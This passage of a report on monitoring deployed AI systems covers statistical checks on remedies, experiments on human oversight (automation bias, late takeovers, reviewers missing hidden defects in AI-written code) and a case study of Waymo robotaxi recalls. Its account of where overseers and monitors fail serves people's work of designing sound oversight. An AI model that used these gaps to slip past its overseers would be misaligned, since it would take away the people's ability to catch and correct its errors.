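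Finally, the operator should keep watching the indicator that revealed the problem, without changing its definition. An improvement in the first month may be misleading. The first delivery robot's indicator raised an alarm after more than six failures in 300 encounters. If the robot's true failure rate was 1%, a month with seven failures was bad luck, and the next month would have three on average even if nobody changed anything. Conditions may also have become easier. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in patients and changes in a model's performance. A hospital could use the same approach to check whether it had fixed its robot or just had fewer patients with drip stands.

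### How many trouble-free encounters are enough

Suppose the hospital wants to show that the fault rate has fallen tenfold, from one in 500 encounters to one in 5,000. By the 3/n rule, it needs 15,000 encounters (3 × 5,000) without a failure to be 95% confident. The table compares this with more modest claims, assuming that observers record 300 encounters a month.

| Claim about the fault | Trouble-free encounters needed | Time needed |
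|---|---|---|
| It is rarer than before. | 1,500 | 5 months |
| It has at least halved. | 3,000 | 10 months |
| It has fallen at least tenfold. | 15,000 | 50 months |

One failure would raise the number of encounters needed to support the last claim to about 23,700. Even if a remedy had cut the failure rate exactly tenfold, the hospital should expect three failures in 15,000 encounters and would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. To have an 80% chance of no failures in that many encounters, the robot would need a failure rate of about one in 67,000. A hospital that required zero failures would therefore reject many remedies that had achieved the reduction it wanted.

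Knowing the cause makes the task much easier. The robot originally failed in one of every 25 encounters with drip stands, so a tenfold improvement would mean one failure in 250. The hospital can demonstrate this with 750 staged encounters without a failure, which would take ten working days at 75 a day. This evidence is convincing only if the staged encounters are varied and realistic, and if drip stands were involved in every original failure. The hospital should also continue its ordinary monitoring, because the staged encounters would not reveal a new problem with wheelchairs.

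### Over-correction and the harm of stopping

A remedy can solve one problem and create another. Suppose the supplier of the brain-bleed tool responds to a missed bleed by making the tool more sensitive. In a sample like the audited one, the tool might then catch 104 bleeds instead of 96, but raise 180 false alarms instead of 69. Each extra bleed caught would come with about 14 extra false alarms, and only 37% of the flags would be correct. If radiologists began to ignore the flags, patients could end up worse off.

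The drone example has a similar difficulty. With safe landing zones on the roofs, the drone can avoid the robot however unreliable its radio connection is. But it may have to wait on a roof for an extremely long time for the robot to move away from the delivery point. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest adding the battery's charge to the model. A team that checked only for collisions would miss the long wait, so every remedy needs at least one indicator of whether the system is still useful.

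Pausing a system can harm people too. In the British audit, radiologists described two of the tool's correct flags as good catches of subtle bleeding. At that rate, the company would lose about ten such catches a month during a pause. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the audit does not show whether the radiologists who first reported the scans would have found the bleeds without help.

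Evidence also suggests that pausing such a tool may do little harm. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites one study that found no improvement in detection or reporting time, and another in which timely detection did not lead to faster treatment. A cautious pause is easier to justify for a tool like this, where a radiologist reads every scan, than for an insulin system that adjusts doses while its user is asleep.

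Operators should therefore measure a system's benefits while it is working normally, so that they can weigh them against the risk when a revision rule requires a decision. They should keep measuring during a pause. If radiologists take twice as long to report urgent bleeds without the tool, the hospital has reason to speed up the remedy or restore the tool for some scans. If nothing gets worse, it has reason to ask whether it needs the tool.

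## Whether human overseers notice problems and act in time

An intervention can work only if somebody notices the problem, understands it and acts before it causes serious harm. In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected too late to stop their car from moving off again. In many recent experiments, people missed problems even though they had much more time.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have:

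- causal power: they can change what the system does, or what happens as a result
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it
- self-control: they can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does nothing a "pseudo-option", because it gives the overseer no causal power. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars may have a working button but lack self-control, if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

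Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy means the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

Even the simpler aims involve five steps. The information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it, interpret it correctly, have the means to act and use them in time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

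### Taking over after a period of watching

Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument against relying on handovers in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the experience they need when the automation fails.

People also become less likely to notice rare but important events the longer they watch for them, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. Railways have long used pedals or buttons that drivers must press regularly to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers can learn to press these automatically, even when they are no longer properly aware of their surroundings.

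*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving-simulator test of handovers with 45 participants. The simulated car steered, accelerated and braked by itself in city traffic, but the driver had to watch the road. Each participant made five 25-minute drives, one or two days apart. Late in the fifth drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and a construction barrier about 50 metres beyond it. The car gave no warning, and its display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, the driver had 5.8 seconds after reaching the sign to avoid a crash.

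| | System had worked perfectly until then | System had asked the driver to take over five times per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who were used to taking over reacted sooner. A randomly chosen driver from that group had about a 67% chance of reacting faster than one from the other group (95% confidence interval 51% to 84%). The car tracked drivers' eyes and warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty, but this did not prevent the late reactions.

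The researchers ran the two groups as separate studies, and most participants were young men. Neither group drove by hand or met the failure on its first drive. The results therefore show that many drivers reacted late, but not how much of the delay came from drivers growing used to the automation.

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers. Mean takeover times in the underlying studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a car designed around the mean would leave them too little time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-car tests in which two cars prompted the driver to take over only about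 half a second before the car left its lane.

### Finding errors that nothing points to

People who check finished work have more time than drivers, but they may see no reason to use that time. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

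Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. People with more experience of AI agents did no better, but more skilled programmers did. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

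A third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, far more than one would expect in a mature system. Overseers might do worse when errors are rare, but professionals responsible for a real product might check more carefully than volunteers in a laboratory.

An assurance case should therefore treat a human reviewer as a barrier with a measured success rate, like the barriers in a bow-tie diagram. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. In the coding study, the success rate was 75% on the easiest task and 8% on the hardest. Suppose half of a system's errors are as hard to catch as those in the easiest task, and half as hard as those in the hardest. One reviewer would miss 58.5% of them. If a second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would miss 34% (0.585²). But both would struggle with the same errors, so they would miss about 45%.

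### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

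Experience offers overseers some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
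|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A general course on AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. After adjustment, this group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

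The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap reflects the loss of useful help, not the harm of being misled. In a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), wrong advice reduced accuracy below baseline, so it was worse than no advice.

Those experiments concern clinical accuracy. The best evidence on an ethical claim comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, where Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either biased or programmed to be fair. Participants followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether the system was biased or fair.

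The professionals rejected the machine's advice 45% of the time, but they did not reject biased advice more often than fair advice. A fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). An operator therefore cannot cite the presence of a human decision-maker as evidence that its decisions are fair.

### Whether people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a random score from people with AI would beat a random score from people alone about 65% of the time.

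However, in the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The same team had found a similar loss in 2024, in 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in those earlier experiments, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss was concentrated in decision-making, while combinations did better at creating content.

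*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports on a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. If newer models outperform their overseers by a wider margin, people who override them indiscriminately could do more damage.

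These results mean that an operator has to demonstrate the benefit of human oversight, because putting a person in charge does not guarantee it. They do not show that operators should remove the person. The experiments varied widely, and choosing the better of two solo performances after the fact slightly favours the solo side. More importantly, average performance is a poor measure of protection against rare disasters. An overseer who adds many small mistakes but prevents one death could lower the average and still be worth having.

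Dividing the work between people and AI may help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this association may not be causal.

### Workload, alarms, lost skill and blame

One person can often supervise several machines, but delays grow faster than the number of machines. Suppose each delivery robot asks for help once an hour on average and each request takes about two minutes. With ten robots, the supervisor is busy a third of the time. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of one minute. Doubling the number of robots to 20 raises the average wait to four minutes. If a network fault makes all 20 ask for help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes.

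A supervisor may also notice only some of the machines' errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person could check whether the results made physical sense. A person can therefore be useful to such a team without being an adequate safeguard alone.

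False alarms use up people's attention and lead them to stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. In the earlier example of a car's image detector, an overseer who dismissed every alarm would be right 98% of the time. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may also mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

The evidence that overseers lose their skills is weaker than Bainbridge's argument might suggest. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) warns about premature acceptance of AI answers, but relies largely on opinion and survey papers. An operator could measure any loss of skill directly by regularly testing staff without the system.

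Organisations can discourage intervention without meaning to. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability could make overseers more attentive, but could also deter them from overriding the system if they have to write a report every time they do. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking staff to explain briefly a random sample of their decisions, including those in which they accepted the system's advice.

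### Responsibility without control

Critics of human oversight argue that it can legitimise a flawed system and leave a person to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues describe this as giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. This would happen, for example, if a car gave its driver half a second's warning before a crash and the carmaker later described the crash as the driver's failure to take over.

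Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this view, the driver is not responsible for failing to respond to the late warning, but may still be responsible for failing to watch the road earlier if an attentive person could have seen the danger in time to act.

Overseers who could have looked at the relevant information and chose not to are responsible for that choice, so careless overseers can't escape responsibility by remaining ignorant. This argument is less convincing when boredom or an impossible workload caused the lapse, because the organisation designed the job.

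Lack of control also affects how overseers see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment that people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash. An employer could still blame an overseer who felt this way, so an incident record should state what the overseer could see and do, and how long they had. If nobody in that position could have prevented the harm, the operator should treat the incident as a design failure.

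### What improves oversight

Practice with the system's actual failures looks more promising than general training. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, drivers who had regularly taken over reacted faster. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though some of that improvement may have come from familiarity with the tasks. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that feedback on outcomes can help people judge their own decisions and the AI's advice.

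Interfaces can help people decide which AI advice to question. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with wrong AI advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, calculated from three other models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial could not separate the effects of the two cues, and the light could be green for a wrong answer if the other models made the same mistake.

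*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 48 drivers in which a display projected what the car had detected, or where it planned to go, onto the driver's view. A missing box around a pedestrian meant that the car had not detected them. Showing what the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, which appeared to explain why they took over control better. Showing the planned route increased trust more, but that is less useful if the plan is wrong.

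In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Operators should therefore test an interface by counting the errors people catch rather than asking whether they like it.

Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have more time than they are likely to need, but worse when the allowance is unnecessarily long. The evidence is less clear on whether more time helps people check finished work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but finding a defect also gave them more work to do.

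The case for giving overseers authority rests mostly on logic, since a person who cannot stop or change a system cannot prevent the harm it causes. The experiments above do not show how much formal authority improves outcomes. An operator can at least run drills to check that the stop button works, that staff know they may use it, and that managers support staff who stop the system over a false alarm.

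### What to decide at once and what to review later

A person is well placed to act in real time when a clear signal calls for a decision and the system can wait safely for an answer. For example, a delivery robot that has stopped in an empty corridor can ask a person which way to go. Real-time oversight also suits some ethical claims, since a nurse can stop the robot when a patient objects. A radiologist can check a tool's answer on each scan, preferably after forming an independent opinion. Sterz and colleagues warn that seeing the machine's answer first can distort a person's judgement.

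Slower review is better for problems that look normal when cases are viewed individually, such as discrimination, a gradual rise in errors or plausible mistakes in long documents. Reviewers need random samples, a second source of evidence and enough time to examine it. The operator can add known errors to the sample without telling reviewers which they are. The share of these errors that reviewers catch indicates the quality of the review better than their confidence does.

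Neither arrangement is suitable for a silent failure seconds before a collision. The driver should still be free to brake, but the safety case should not depend on the driver doing so. The system needs automatic protection that does not share the fault, or the operator should keep the system out of conditions where such a failure could kill someone.

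## Waymo's robotaxis, 2025 to 2026: three problems from detection to remedy

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By November 2026 it was running in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Over the previous 14 months its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, driven into closed freeway lanes and entered flooded roads.

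In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if it owns the vehicles and the remedy is a software update. Readers can use these reports to trace each problem from detection to remedy, although the chronology in them is Waymo's own. All three problems concern safety, but the school-bus case also raised the ethical question of who should decide how much risk children may face while engineers work on a remedy.

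### School buses: a fault that came with an update

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, close to students getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's software was then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

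Waymo's own monitoring also detected an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists this as the first known case of the fault, but engineers recognised it as such only later. They found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars were passing stopped buses.

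The software had long included features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. The software could then wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road. The feature that moved the car had caused no known problem of this kind until the new prediction method began to trigger it.

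Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but none of those miles tested the August release. Koopman also points out this weakness of mileage records in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a software change outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed its report, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* dates the notice to 8 November, but the report describes decisions made in December, so that date must be wrong.

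The recall report links 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. But the Austin Independent School District in Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Even if all 12 were issued in Austin, at least eight others either had a different cause or had a cause Waymo had not yet traced. So before Waymo filed the recall, there was already good reason to doubt that one software change would solve the whole problem.

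### The request to stop during school hours

On 20 November the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating there while students were getting on and off buses, until the company had finished its updates and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. According to The Robot Report, the district counted 19 illegal passings in its letter. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would fix the problem, and in one case a student was still in the road. The Atlanta district also asked Waymo not to give rides at those times, according to Education Week (2026).

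Waymo refused Austin's request. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, when announcing the recall, the company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service. Waymo had some grounds for confidence, since its engineers had found a specific cause and, according to the recall report, had successfully validated the change. However, the recall report does not describe the tests or what they measured, so an outsider could not judge how strong that evidence was.

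Waymo also had alternatives to pausing service for a few hours a day. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used school-bus tracking apps to keep the cars away from the buses. Either would have preserved much of the service while the company gathered evidence that the update worked.

The district could only ask Waymo to pause, and Waymo, which had the power to do so, would lose fares if it did. A revision rule agreed with the district before the school year could have settled the matter. For example, it could have kept cars away from bus stops after a second confirmed passing until an outside reviewer had seen the results of the remedy. Koopman similarly asks whether people outside the company should take part in such decisions.

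### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next. The board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall.

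After three other cars had passed the bus, the Waymo car's software sent a question to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus was flashing its lights and had both stop arms out. The Waymo car then drove past the bus, as did the car behind it, and nobody was hurt.

In the fault that Waymo had traced in October, the software moved the car off because it had miscalculated. This time the car waited for advice, and a human assistant gave the wrong answer. Changing the software's priorities would not correct that mistake. The right remedy depends on the cause, which the NTSB had not determined when it published its preliminary account in March. Waymo would need to improve the video if the assistant had a poor view of the bus, or change the workload if the assistant was rushed.

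The wrong "No" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could therefore set a stricter test for acting on a "No". For example, the software could accept a "Yes" at once but require a second opinion on a "No", or it could keep the car still for as long as its cameras detected an extended stop arm.

Remote assistance was in practice part of Waymo's safety case, so the company would need to measure how often its assistants answer this question correctly, for example by testing them on recorded scenes.

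### Whether the school-bus remedy worked

By late January the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, and the violations had continued after the recall. On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the last car received the update, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy is adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA also wants to establish what caused these later incidents.

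Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is better evidence than the validation Waymo mentioned in 2025, because it comes from ordinary use. Austin's 20 citations by 1 December came over roughly 15 weeks of school, or about 1.3 a week. If the period without citations included 18 weeks of school, the 3/n rule allows a true rate as high as 3/18 a week, or one citation every six weeks. Even that would be about an eighth of the earlier rate.

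That calculation assumes that the cars met about as many stopped buses as before and that cameras and police were just as likely to catch a violation. The number of passings per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses would be more convincing, and Waymo's engineers evidently track the rate of such events. A car can also pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

Waymo's statement and NHTSA's doubts can both be justified. If violations continued through the winter and then stopped, the November 2025 update was not enough, and a later change, such as another software update or better training for remote staff, may have solved the problem. Waymo would need to identify which change worked, because otherwise a future release could undo it without anyone noticing.

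### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

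Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. The software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger, Elliot Slade, described a ride that month in which the car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it. "This is it. We're dead," he recalled telling his fiancée, in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

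The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and the Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered a construction zone.

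Remote staff are of limited use at freeway speeds. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026), the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins points to the delay in communicating with them. At 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres a second, so it covers more than 150 metres during a five-second exchange. Remote staff could help a car leave a construction zone, but the car itself has to avoid entering one.

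Waymo began a gradual return to freeways on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, was still reporting it as news on 29 July. The recall report describes what the new software was meant to do, but gives no test results or number of further incursions that would trigger another pause.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents listing eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

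California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). In May the company had restricted freeway driving one day after the Bay Area incidents. In November it took six days after the Burlingame incident to suspend freeway rides, even though it now had evidence that a previous remedy had not fully worked. Three more incidents happened during those six days.

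The recall documents describe at least 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The later incursions show that the cars could still enter closed lanes. The totals cannot show whether the June software made the cars safer per mile, because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period and added Austin's freeways before the second.

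The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day, seven on another and three on two others. All the cars share the same design, so if one misreads a closure, others that arrive there are likely to make the same mistake. When one human driver goes past the cones, the next may well notice the danger and stay out. After the first incursion, the operator should therefore route every other car away from that site within minutes, without waiting for a committee to meet.

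Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. California's regulator said they were recurring and had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The regulator will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. At the end of the month the company was still working on the remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

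Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

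### Flooded roads

On 4 April 2026 an empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio, according to Traffic Technology Today. Sixteen days later another empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in the same city. Its software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it, and the flood carried the car into Salado Creek. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that nobody was injured.

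Waymo restricted its service that day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy, applied through weather-related controls and map changes. In effect, this narrowed the cars' operational design domain. Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Sources date the recall anywhere from 30 April to 6 May. NHTSA's letter dates Waymo's report 1 May, but the submission date on the report is 6 May.

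The restriction took effect quickly, but it relied on Waymo knowing where water would collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. By October, the company said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). A month without incidents would be weak evidence of a fix if the weather was dry. A useful test would count how often the cars stopped or turned back at deep water, which Waymo could stage on a closed track.

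### What the three problems have in common

| | School buses | Freeway construction zones | Flooded roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 | 4 April 2026 |
| How the problem came to light | Waymo's monitoring, a media report and cameras on buses | Waymo's review of incidents, and later also police encounters | Cars stranded or swept away by water |
| First restriction on service | None found in the recall report | After the review that began on 20 April | 20 April 2026 |
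| Time from first event to new software | 44 days | 66 days | Several months |
| Check on the remedy in use | Citations, then a federal query | Further incursions, then a state ban | Waymo's statement that it had fixed the problem |

The fastest interventions were restrictions, because Waymo could change where its cars drove without writing new software. The exception was the school bus problem, for which Waymo went straight to a software update and declined to restrict the service, so students remained exposed to any part of the problem the update missed.

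In at least some incidents in each group, the cars had detected the danger. They slowed or stopped for the school buses but then moved off, and the software detected the flood but let the car continue. On the freeway, the software sometimes gave other hazards a higher priority than the construction zone. Waymo therefore needed indicators of what the cars did after detecting a danger, such as the share of school bus stops that ended before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

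Each freeway remedy also seems to have targeted the particular cause of the previous failure. Better information about planned closures addressed the events in Phoenix, and the June software addressed the cones in the Bay Area. The indicator for both should have tested the broader claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes, which can still be false after a remedy has completely removed one cause.

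### Why a good average can hide a recurring fault

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. In December 2025 it claimed five times fewer injury-related crashes and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. By November 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries.

Independent analysis partly supports the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year, but it had also put more cars on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 by 19 November. Without the number of miles each company drove, this count cannot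 show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than other companies' cars.

A fleet can be safe on average and still have a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, of which an average of 0.1 would involve a stopped school bus. A fleet that was 82% safer in every situation would have 18 crashes. If it was instead ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, it would have 1 crash there and about 18 elsewhere. Its overall reduction would be 81% instead of 82%, a difference few people would notice, although the danger to children at bus stops would be ten times as high as with human drivers.

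The actual effect on the crash figures may have been even smaller, because Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault. But this is weak evidence that the passings were harmless. Even if none of Austin's 23 incidents led to a collision, the chance of one could be as high as 12% per passing.

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo maintained that its cars were better than human drivers even before the fixes. Human drivers do break this law, as five of them did beside the Waymo car on 12 January. Settling the disagreement would require comparing violations per encounter with a stopped bus, using the same cameras for Waymo's cars and human drivers.

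Koopman also argues that a person who broke the law around school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person drives far fewer miles than Waymo's fleet. But according to Koopman, only 2% of drivers in Austin reoffend after the bus cameras catch them, whereas Waymo's software kept making similar mistakes for months.

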